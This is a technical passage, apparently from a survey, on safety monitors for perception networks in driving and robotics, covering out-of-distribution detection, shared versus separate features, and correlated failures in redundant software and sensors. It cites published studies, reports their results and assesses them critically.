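A monitor can also ignore features and check whether the detector's output obeys a rule. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built such a monitor, FAME, for a camera detector in a driving simulator. Its rule requires the detector to find any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90 percent of frames.

The test covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of these. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40 percent of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in the glare of a low sun. The monitor detected the loss because the detector had already found the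 pedestrian, who then vanished from its output while still close to the car.

In the two scenarios without an alarm, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to pedestrians, and the monitor relies on the detector to identify them, so the wrong label also prevented the alarm. The two failures clearly had a common cause, although the monitor read none of the detector's features.

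Yang and Wang treat the two misses as a gap in the rules and propose another rule, that a real pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". This is easy to check in the simulator, because the software has the pedestrians' true positions. On the road, a monitor would need another source of information to detect that an object labeled "statue" is a pedestrian, and adding rules for the same output does not provide one.

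Catching 29 of 31 errors is also less impressive than it looks. Yang and Wang counted an error whenever the detector broke the rule that the monitor checks, so the monitor was bound to do well unless the detector's output hid the violation. With only 31 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 79 to 99 percent. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, so the false-alarm rate there is below 3.6 percent per scenario, with the same confidence.

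### Misleading backgrounds in the training data

Most experiments on errors do not show why the network and the monitor failed on the same input. Some researchers avoid this problem by building a cause of failure into the training data. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied the share of birds that appeared on a matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land). When that share is 50 percent, the background gives no clue to the class, but at 90 percent a network can do quite well from the background alone.

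They then tested the energy score on landscapes without any birds and on unrelated images. Since the network can only answer "waterbird" or "landbird", every answer is wrong, and every image that passes the monitor is a silent failure. These are the miss rates at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images:

| Test images | 50% matching backgrounds | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 60% | 74% | 74% |
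| House numbers | 15% | 26% | 44% |
| Scenes from the iSUN collection | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Scenes from the LSUN collection | 23% | 43% | 53% |

The monitor got worse as the correlation grew, even for images unrelated to water or land. These numbers are averages over four training runs, with standard deviations between 5 and 24 percentage points, so the size of each increase is uncertain.

The planted correlation only partly explains why the monitor missed landscapes. The monitor missed 60 percent of them even when the background gave no clue, and the correlation added about 14 percentage points. A picture of a lake looks much like a picture of a waterbird on a lake, so these images would be difficult for many monitors.

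The correlation misleads both the network and the monitor. Suppose the network's logit for "waterbird" is the evidence for a waterbird's shape plus twice the evidence for water, and the logit for "landbird" is 0. An image of a lake with no bird may have a shape value of 0 and a water value of 3. The logit is then 6, which gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.998, and the energy is low as well. More water raises the probability further, and Ming and colleagues prove that the network can assign such inputs any level of confidence short of certainty. In their experiment, the network classified 94 percent of the water landscapes as waterbirds.

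Monitors that read features helped much more with unrelated images than with landscapes. When 70 percent of backgrounds matched, the Mahalanobis distance missed 1 percent of unrelated images and softmax missed 48 percent. For landscapes, they missed 69 and 75 percent respectively. Another network learned to recognise grey hair from photographs in which most grey-haired people were men. When Ming and colleagues showed it bald men, the five monitors they tried missed between 71 and 84 percent of them. Features helped more in a simpler test with coloured digits, where the Mahalanobis distance missed 15 percent of the misleading images and softmax missed 43 percent.

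*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to five image collections and 11 existing monitors. It also proposed a monitor, SPROD, that addresses a weakness of class averages. If most waterbirds in the training data are on water, the class's average feature partly represents water, so the features of an empty lake image lie close to it.

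SPROD first computes one average per class and assigns each training image to the class with the nearest average. It then splits each class into correctly and incorrectly classified images, assuming that the misclassified ones have unusual backgrounds, and computes an average for each group. Finally, SPROD moves every image to the nearest group within its class and recomputes the averages. A new image's suspicion score is its distance to the nearest group average, so waterbirds on land can be compared with their own group's average.

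| Monitor | Average AUROC | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.619 | 88% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.722 | 74% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.803 | 58% |
| SPROD | 0.850 | 49% |

Even SPROD missed about half the unfamiliar images on average and 94 percent of the bald men. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses features, did better than softmax, which uses outputs, on pictures of city and country cars with misleading backgrounds (AUROC 0.918 against 0.385). It did worse in a test with 100 ImageNet classes (0.584 against 0.831).

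SPROD can use a pretrained backbone without further training. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the backbone further on the bird images, detection generally got worse, particularly for monitors that read features. Increasing the share of images whose background matches the bird from 50 to 90 percent did more harm to monitors that read outputs. A plausible explanation is that, with a frozen backbone, only the output head learns the misleading link between water and waterbirds, while the features still represent the bird and the background separately. Further training would let the backbone learn the link too, which would also affect monitors that read its features.

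These experiments tested monitors on images with no bird in them or images of something else entirely, so they do not show how often a monitor catches the network's mistakes on the birds it was trained to recognise. Those mistakes matter more in practice. A network that relies on backgrounds will sometimes mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird, much as a pedestrian detector might fail on a person in an unusual place.

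### Wrong labels in the training data

Wrong labels can also affect both the network and its monitor. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on either correct or partly wrong labels, then applied 20 monitors to each. Some of the wrong labels were mistakes by online annotators, and others were artificial. When 9 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC for recognising unfamiliar images fell by more than 5 percentage points.

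The next table gives each monitor's AUROC for unfamiliar images with the classifier that suited it best, using real labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10:

| Wrong labels | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.936 |
| 9% | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.879 | 0.901 |
| 17% | 0.851 | 0.899 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.863 |

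Every monitor did worse with 40 percent wrong labels than with none, though the decline is uneven, perhaps because each value comes from the best of several classifiers. Random labeling errors generally did more damage than human ones. People tend to mislabel particular classes or ambiguous images, so a network can learn to be less confident about those. Random errors make it less confident about everything, which brings the scores of familiar images closer to those of unfamiliar ones.

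Wrong labels can affect some monitors directly, as well as through the features. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, uses the labels to compute an average for each class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by computing the averages from a smaller set of correctly labelled images, but the monitor worked better with the full training set, mistakes included, so for this monitor more images mattered more than correct labels.

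The researchers also compared the scores of unfamiliar images with those of familiar images that the network got wrong. For softmax, the median AUROC was about 0.5, so its scores were no better than chance at separating the two groups. Only four of the 20 monitors reached a median of 0.6 or more, and the others stayed at or below 0.55. The researchers consider this an important limitation of existing methods, because an OOD monitor is supposed to accept familiar images.

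In a car, it can help if the monitor fails to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones the network misclassifies, because the network is wrong in both cases and an alarm is useful in both. A monitor that separates the two groups well rates the misclassified familiar images as less suspicious, so a threshold chosen for unfamiliar images may let those mistakes through. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether such a monitor would be better used as a failure detector. Their measures compare unfamiliar images with all familiar images, with correctly classified ones and with misclassified ones. None compares correctly classified images with misclassified ones, so the study does not show which monitor catches the most errors as the labels get worse.

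### Shared cause or hard case?

A detector and its monitor can both miss a pedestrian because the backbone lost information that was in the scan, or because the scan contained little information about the person. If the laser hit a distant pedestrian only three times, a second network would probably miss that person too, so giving the monitor its own features would not help much.

The experiments on natural errors cannot separate these explanations. Yatbaz and colleagues labeled whether a frame contains a miss but not which object the detector missed, so their labels cannot be used to check whether the monitor fails mainly on distant or hidden objects. FD-Shifts compares scores for the same network, so all of them depend on what that network computed. The experiments with backgrounds and labels vary a known cause, but they change the network and the monitor together. To isolate the effect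 of sharing features, researchers would also need to test the same errors with a monitor that had never learned from the flawed data.

Suppose a detector misses 200 pedestrians, 100 with five laser points or fewer and 100 with many more. A monitor that reads the detector's features catches 20 of the first group and 80 of the second. If a monitor with its own backbone catches the same numbers at the same false-alarm rate, sharing features has probably done little harm. If it catches 20 and 95 at that rate, the separate features have helped it catch 15 more pedestrians, and a lack of laser points cannot explain the difference.

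## Does a monitor with its own features do better?

A monitor with its own features is often better at recognising unfamiliar scenes, but there is little evidence that it catches more of the primary network's errors. In one direct comparison, replacing a detector's features with those of a foundation model made almost no difference. The best monitor in that study used both sets of features and was trained on examples of the detector's misses.

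### Missed people in photographs

KGFP, the monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues built around DINO, predicts whether the detector YOLOv8 has missed anyone in a photograph. A photograph counts as unsafe if at least one person in it has no matching box with a confidence of 0.5 or more. The researchers trained the monitor and set its threshold on about 64,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They tested it on another 2,693, which show 10,777 people.

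The monitor reads the detector's features at three scales, along with DINO's 768-number summary of the whole image. A small network condenses each source into a vector of 64 numbers, and the suspicion score depends on the angle between the two vectors. Training brings the vectors together when the detector has found everyone and pushes them apart when it has missed someone. The cosine of the angle is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The monitor accepts an image only if the cosine is above 0.843. Two random vectors of 64 numbers have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the researchers expected a strange input to set off an alarm by default.

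Their main measure is the share of people that the detector found in the images the monitor accepted. The threshold allows false alarms on 5 percent of safe validation photographs. The last column averages six collections of unusual images, such as cartoons, tattoos and scenes in bad weather:

| Monitor | Features | Trained to predict misses | People found, COCO | People found, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
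| None | None | No | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | Detector | No | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | Detector | No | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| ViM | DINO | No | 65.2% | 31.7% |
| Small network | DINO | Yes | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | Both | Yes | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The two ViM monitors use the same scoring method on different backbones, and the one with separate features did no better. However, neither improved much on accepting every photograph. Separate features therefore did not make a weak method effective, but this comparison does not show that the two sets of features are equally informative about misses.

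KGFP beats ViM partly because of its training, since ViM learned only from safe photographs. The small network that uses only DINO features is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same error labels as KGFP, and it reached only 69.1 percent. The detector's features therefore seem to matter a lot. One plausible reason is that the detector often represents a half-hidden person but gives the box a score just below 0.5, a pattern that a monitor can learn to detect.

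The study does not include a supervised monitor that reads only the detector's features, so it does not show how much DINO adds. Yatbaz and colleagues' laser-scan monitor is of this type, but their data and detector were too different for a comparison. Replacing DINO with any of three other foundation models changed the result by less than one percentage point. Removing the step that adds information from DINO's features to the detector's features before the final comparison lowered the result by about one point. Both results would be unsurprising if the monitor relied mostly on the detector's features.

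The share of people found among accepted images is also a poor measure of coverage, because it leaves out how many unsafe images the monitor accepted. KGFP's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe photographs was 0.929, but some of this may come from recognising crowds. If a detector misses each person independently with a probability of 10 percent, a photograph of one person is unsafe 10 percent of the time and a photograph of ten people 65 percent of the time. None of the comparison monitors simply counted people, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

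The detector missed about two thirds of the people in the unusual images that KGFP accepted, so KGFP evidently did not reject images just for being unusual. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent recall for new domains as well, but its results contradict this. KGFP helped in bad weather, where the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, but on sketches it did worse than ViM with the detector's features. Its AUROC on the unusual images was still 0.803, so the score ranked them fairly well. Much of the problem probably lies in the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary photographs and did not change.

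### What training without labels leaves out

DINO learned its features without labels, through a task that applies to any image. Such training can leave out the distinctions a monitor needs. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) calls this label blindness and proves that it must occur under certain conditions.

Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁, while the classes that matter depend only on x₂. If the network learns the most compact features z that still solve the training task, then

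I(x₂; z) = 0.

The features contain no information about the classes, so no monitor that reads only these features can distinguish a new class from a familiar one.

For photographs of faces, x₁ could be the person's identity and x₂ the facial expression. A network that learns to match different views of the same face may need only the identity. If it drops everything else, it gives an angry face and a smiling face of the same person the same features. Training only on smiling faces does not change this, because the expression is still irrelevant to the matching task.

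The theorem assumes complete independence and maximal compression, and real networks rarely meet either condition exactly. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to extend the argument to features that keep a little information. Suppose half the test images show familiar classes and half show new ones. Telling them apart perfectly takes one bit per image. If the features carry only 0.1 bits about the difference, any monitor that uses only those features will be wrong at least 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

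The theorem implies that features that compress the image must lose some distinctions, which may or may not matter for driving. It does not identify which distinctions a particular foundation model has lost.

To test for label blindness, the researchers hide a random quarter of the classes in a dataset and check whether a monitor recognises them as unfamiliar. They call this the adjacent OOD test, because the hidden classes look much like the familiar ones. They ran it on seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 dishes, with three random splits of each. These are the average AUROCs:

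| Monitor | Expressions | Cars | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score of a classifier trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbours, features from matching altered copies of images | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Nearest neighbours, features from predicting rotations | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| CLIPN, an image-and-text model, with its "agree to differ" score | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

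Most of the monitors without labels did little better than chance. CLIPN beat the classifier on cars and dishes but failed on expressions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in its pretraining data, which often name a car's make and model, whereas an image captioned "angry" may show a fist rather than a face. Separate features therefore help when their training happened to cover the distinctions the monitor has to make.

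Softmax, which shares everything with the classifier, also did poorly, missing between 81 and 89 percent of the hidden classes at the usual 95 percent threshold. The test is also deliberately hard. Features learned by matching altered copies did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike.

### Gaps on both sides

Training with labels has the opposite weakness, because it can discard everything about an image that does not help to separate the classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, measured both weaknesses with the same nearest-neighbour score. They used DINOv2 either frozen or trained further to recognise the classes in datasets such as satellite images, tissue samples and food. The miss rates are averages over ten datasets at the usual threshold:

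| Features | New classes in the same kind of image | Entirely different images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 trained further on the classes | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Both, in two stages | 65.2% | 3.2% |

The primary network's features, which a monitor can share, represent the task but have gaps left by the network's training. Separate features may fill those gaps but still lack distinctions the task depends on. For example, frozen DINOv2 almost never mistook a handwritten digit for a satellite image, but it was poor at detecting a land type missing from the training classes.

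The two-stage monitor first rejects any image whose frozen DINOv2 features lie far from those of the training images. It then applies a second score to the classifier's own features. This removed most of the weakness on entirely different images but did not help with new classes. In a car, a similar first stage might detect a damaged lens or a failing camera. It would probably help less when the detector confuses a pedestrian with a statue.

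The first stage has costs of its own. Its threshold accepts 99 percent of training images, so it raises a false alarm on about 1 percent of similar new ones. At ten frames a second, that is one every ten seconds. A few odd training images can also stretch the threshold. In a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop, the two-stage monitor missed 52.5 percent of entirely different images. Accepting 98 percent of training images instead of 99 reduced this to 27.9 percent. (The averages in the table leave out the rock collection.)

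### Foundation models on the road

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor with its own features on street scenes. The monitor uses a foundation model to compute features for the primary network's training images, then models how densely those features fill each region of the feature space. It flags a new image as suspicious if the image's features fall in a sparse region. A normalizing flow gave the best results. This is a network that learns a reversible mapping from the features to a simple bell-shaped distribution, in which density is easy to compute.

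The researchers compared these monitors with scores from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German-style urban street scenes. The strongest of those scores was GradNorm, which uses the network's activations and gradients. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for unfamiliar images:

| Monitor | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
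| GradNorm, from the segmentation network | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours, from the segmentation network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Swin-B trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grounding DINO, a foundation model trained to find objects from text descriptions, had the highest AUROC in every test. Being separate from the segmentation network does not alone explain this, because CLIP's ResNet-50 is also separate and has the same backbone design as that network, but did worse than GradNorm in fog and rain. Grounding DINO also did better than a network of the same Swin-B design trained only on ImageNet, so its pretraining made a difference.

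The choice of foundation model mattered a lot. At the usual threshold, the large DINOv2 model missed at least 70 percent of images with dense artificial fog, while Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow missed none. But Grounding DINO still missed about a third of the images in real rain. Artificial rain puts drops on the lens, which are probably easier to recognise than a wet street.

In one experiment, Keser and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity predicts errors. They ran three segmentation networks on images of streets in India and ranked the images by the Grounding DINO monitor's familiarity score. Segmentation quality is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. For the ResNet-50 network, it was 43.6 percent on all the images and 49.4 percent on the most familiar quarter. The familiarity score was therefore somewhat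 related to errors, but discarding three quarters of the images improved quality by only about six percentage points.

At the usual threshold, the same monitor flagged nearly every Indian image as unfamiliar, so in a car it would sound an alarm almost constantly. The researchers did not repeat the ranking with the segmentation networks' own scores, so the experiment cannot show whether separate features predict errors better than shared ones.

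### Monitors that model whole images

A generative model learns to produce images like its training data or to estimate how probable an image is. It needs neither the primary network nor its labels, so it looks attractive as a separate monitor. It can raise an alarm when it gives an image a low probability or, like SMIRK's autoencoder, when it reconstructs the image badly.

Generative models are known to sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Suppose training images have 1,000 independent pixels, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The log-density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. That sum is about 1,000 for a typical training image and 0 for a blank one, so the blank image's log-density is about 500 higher. A monitor that flags low-density images will never flag the blank image, although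 nothing like it occurs in the training data. Real images are far more complicated, but they too can have a high density and still be atypical, and fitting the model more closely to the familiar data does not necessarily help.

Monitors that rely on reconstruction have different problems. In the adjacent OOD test, Yang and colleagues included a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The monitor hides squares of the image in a checkerboard pattern, has the model fill them in, and compares the result with the original. Its AUROC was between 0.516 and 0.553 across the three datasets and two ways of measuring the difference. A model that has learned to generate cars can presumably also complete a picture of an unfamiliar car.

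A monitor of this kind also has no information about the primary network, so it won't raise an alarm when a detector misses an ordinary-looking pedestrian on an ordinary street.

### Two studies of robot arms

Two 2026 studies of robots that handle objects appear to reach opposite conclusions. In both, the monitor checks a policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The errors to be caught are failed tasks, such as dropping an object, rather than missed detections.

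*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) monitors a policy called π0.5 with a linear formula that uses the policy's internal activations to estimate what fraction of the task remains. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, the robot should have 40 percent of the task left at step 60. If the formula estimates 70 percent, the suspicion score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The formula is trained only on successful runs and takes 0.026 milliseconds to compute.

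The researchers tested it in simulation on 600 runs of six tasks, half of them failures. They measured AUROC both for whole runs and for individual time steps, where every step after the failure counted as bad:

| Monitor | Features | Learns from failures | Whole runs | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, logpO version | DINO | No | 0.881 | 0.857 |
| FAIL-Detect, logpZO version | Policy | No | 0.904 | 0.888 |
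| Progress probe | Policy | No | 0.909 | 0.788 |
| SAFE-MLP | Policy | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 |

As a group, the monitors that read the policy's activations did best, although the progress probe was worse than the DINO monitor on individual time steps. Of the two closely related FAIL-Detect monitors, the one using internal activations had a small lead over the one using DINO. On tasks absent from the monitors' training, the DINO version did better, with an AUROC of 0.667 on whole runs compared with 0.634 for internal activations. The progress probe still reached 0.900 on these tasks.

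On a real robot arm, internal activations had a larger advantage. Averaging the time-step AUROCs of the six tasks gives 0.76 for FAIL-Detect with policy activations, 0.72 for the progress probe and 0.51 for FAIL-Detect with DINO. The paper gives the probe an average of 0.78, which does not match its scores for the separate tasks. The probe's AUROC was only 0.26 when the robot poured coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. If so, the policy and its monitor would both miss the spilled beans.

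Elapsed time may explain part of the probe's success. The expected remaining fraction falls with every step, so even a probe that always gave the same estimate would produce a rising suspicion score. Failed runs that continue to the time limit would score higher than successful runs that end early. None of the comparison monitors used elapsed time alone.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) favour separate features. Their monitor has a detector, which uses frozen DINOv2 features of the current camera images to judge whether the task is failing, and a predictor, which estimates how those features will change if the robot carries out the policy's proposed movements. Either can raise the alarm. Both learn from successful and failed runs, with a target that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed run.

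The study's main measure, time-weighted accuracy, is higher when a monitor catches failures earlier. A failure caught 30 percent of the way through a run scores 0.7, and a missed failure scores 0. The final score is halfway between the average of these values over all failures and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises an alarm at the start.

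For the OpenVLA policy, plain DINOv2 features scored 0.635 and SAFE-MLP, which reads the policy's activations, scored 0.622. ReAP's detector scored 0.671 and its complete monitor 0.701. For π0, SAFE-MLP scored 0.758, ReAP's detector 0.750 and the complete monitor 0.780. The complete monitor also uses the policy's proposed movements, so it is not entirely separate from the policy.

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues trained SAFE-MLP, which uses the policy's internal activations, with the same failure label for every moment of a failed run. Its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm) was 0.797, compared with 0.770 for ReAP, which uses DINOv2 features. But SAFE-MLP then raised its alarms so late that its time-weighted accuracy was 0.498, lower than ReAP's. The ranking therefore depended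 on the measure, even with the same policy and tasks. The training also differed between the studies, since the DINO monitor in the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues was not trained on failures.

A monitor with its own features can still be used when the policy changes. A ReAP monitor trained on OpenVLA's runs scored 0.746 on π0, not far below the 0.780 of one trained on π0 itself. The loss was larger from π0 to OpenVLA, where the score fell from 0.701 to 0.629. A monitor fitted to OpenVLA's activations could not take π0's as input, because they have 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096.

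These results probably overstate how well separate features work as a check on perception. A cup dropped by a robot is visible to any camera, but an image looks the same whether or not a detector finds the pedestrian in it. Only the detector's features or output can show that it missed the pedestrian.

### When both start from the same pretrained model

Two networks that seem separate can be built on the same pretrained model. Suppose one supplier builds a pedestrian detector on DINOv2 and another builds the monitor on it. If both keep DINOv2 frozen and get all their information about the image from it, they fully share a backbone, even if they run on different computers.

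If each supplier trains its copy further, the weights diverge, and two inputs with identical features in one copy can get different features in the other. The copies still share the pretraining data and may keep some of the same gaps. How much they have in common depends on how far the later training changes them.

Further training can change a network's features a lot. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, it raised DINOv2's miss rate from 0.9 to 25.4 percent on entirely different images. Yang and colleagues' later work on networks that learn from a single kind of image also found that DINOv2's features varied in fewer and fewer independent directions as such training went on. A frozen copy can therefore retain information that the primary network has lost, even though both started as the same network.

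The two-stage monitor allows a rough check of whether a common origin for the filter and classifier does harm. With nearest neighbours in the second stage, it missed 3.2 percent of entirely different images when both came from DINOv2, and 2.5 percent when the classifier came instead from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. That difference is small, but the frozen filter catches most such images, so the classifier's origin could have had little effect.

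The policy in the robot study, π0.5, is based on PaliGemma, a pretrained model of images and text. A progress probe on the original PaliGemma detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for a probe on the policy's activations. Most of the information the probe needs was therefore available before the policy learned to move a robot. A PaliGemma monitor would run as a separate network, but anything PaliGemma represents poorly could be hard for the policy to recognise too.

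A monitor and the primary network it guards can also come to share an origin after the design is finished. Yang and colleagues improved their classifiers by training them to predict part of DINOv2's features. Training a primary network this way may well make it safer, but it also makes a DINOv2 monitor less separate from it. An engineer who assessed the monitor before the change would have to assess it again.

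None of these studies counts how often two descendants of one model miss the same input, and this can't be calculated from average miss rates. On new classes, frozen DINOv2 missed 79.7 percent of images and the further-trained version missed 61.9 percent. If the misses were independent, the two would miss the same image 49 percent of the time. The true figure could be anywhere from 42 percent, if the misses overlapped as little as possible, to 62 percent, if the frozen version missed every image that the further-trained version missed. Researchers would have to record the misses image by image to find out.

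## Do separately built networks and checkers fail independently?

Separately built networks and checkers tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Building them separately can keep a weakness in one backbone from affecting both, but a pedestrian in the dark is still hard for both to detect. Software engineers faced the same problem long before cars used neural networks.

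### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If two programs each failed on one input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether a small anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million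 more random inputs.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all 323. By chance, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

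The students could make the same mistakes without copying from each other. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to compute the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those.

These were short programs, mostly by people with little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

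Redundancy still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs, drawn from the 27 and deciding by vote, were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. Some groups were worse than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee that a particular system will benefit. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) says the idea has recently attracted new interest because language models have made additional versions cheap to write.

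### When some inputs are harder than others

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs can fail together even when their programmers work in complete isolation. It models each program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write for the task. The share of these programs that fail on an input x is θ(x), which later work calls the difficulty of x.

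On any one input, two separately drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the result under independence. The second is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only make joint failures more common.

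The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Suppose 90 percent of inputs are easy and 10 percent are hard, and each of two separately built networks fails with probability 0.001 on an easy input and 0.1 on a hard one. Each network's average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. If the networks failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0109² = 0.00012 of them. If they fail independently only within each group, both fail on 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010 of inputs, about eight times as many.

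The second network fails on about 9 percent of the inputs where the first fails, compared with about 1 percent of all inputs. The rate is higher because about 92 percent of the first network's failures are on hard inputs, where the second network fails one time in ten.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that the failures are independent only if all inputs are equally hard, apart from inputs that practically never occur. Pedestrian detection does not meet this condition, because a person nearby in daylight is much easier to detect than a distant one at night.

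The networks in this example share no features and no training run. So if a detector and its monitor both miss a pedestrian, that alone is not evidence that shared features caused the failure.

### Choosing different weaknesses

An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions built with different methods. If the methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

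P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative when inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Popov and Strigini's formula for a network and its checker has a similar term.

Suppose each method has its own hard 10 percent of inputs, with the same failure rates as before. The rate of joint failures then depends on how much the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

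| Overlap between the hard inputs | Share of inputs on which both fail |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.00100 |
| Half | 0.00051 |
| As much as chance would produce | 0.00012 |
| None | 0.00002 |

With no overlap, joint failures are rarer than they would be under independence. Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in theory. Littlewood and colleagues note that it happened in a somewhat contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but not among Knight and Leveson's programs. They see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

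Under the model, a car is better served by a checker that works well where the primary network is weak. For example, a laser scanner supplies its own light, so it may help a camera network more at night than a second camera would. But the checker also has to be good enough on the inputs that are hard for the network. If it fails on 15 percent of them, the joint failure rate is at least 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0015, even if the checker does worst on other inputs. That rate is higher than for two networks built with the same method.

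Keeping teams apart can also do harm. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because this would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes can make all versions wrong in the same way. Two perception teams that use the same labelling rules face a similar risk.

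### The argument from different sensors

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving technology company Mobileye, proposes using redundancy to reduce the amount of testing. The target is at most one safety-critical perception error per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

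One proposal is to build three subsystems that use different technologies, such as cameras, radar and laser scanners. The car would treat a situation as safe if at least two of the three classify it as safe, so it would overlook a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

The argument allows some dependence between subsystems. If each subsystem fails with probability at most p, the argument assumes that any two fail together with probability at most cp², where c is a constant. Any of the three pairs of subsystems can miss a danger together or report one that is not there, so the total probability of error is at most 6cp². With p = 1/100,000 per hour and c = 1, the bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours, so on the order of 100,000 hours of test data for each subsystem would be enough.

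Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the physics of the sensors to support the assumption that failures are independent. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, but a camera is more likely to miss an object, while a laser scanner is more likely to report one that does not exist.

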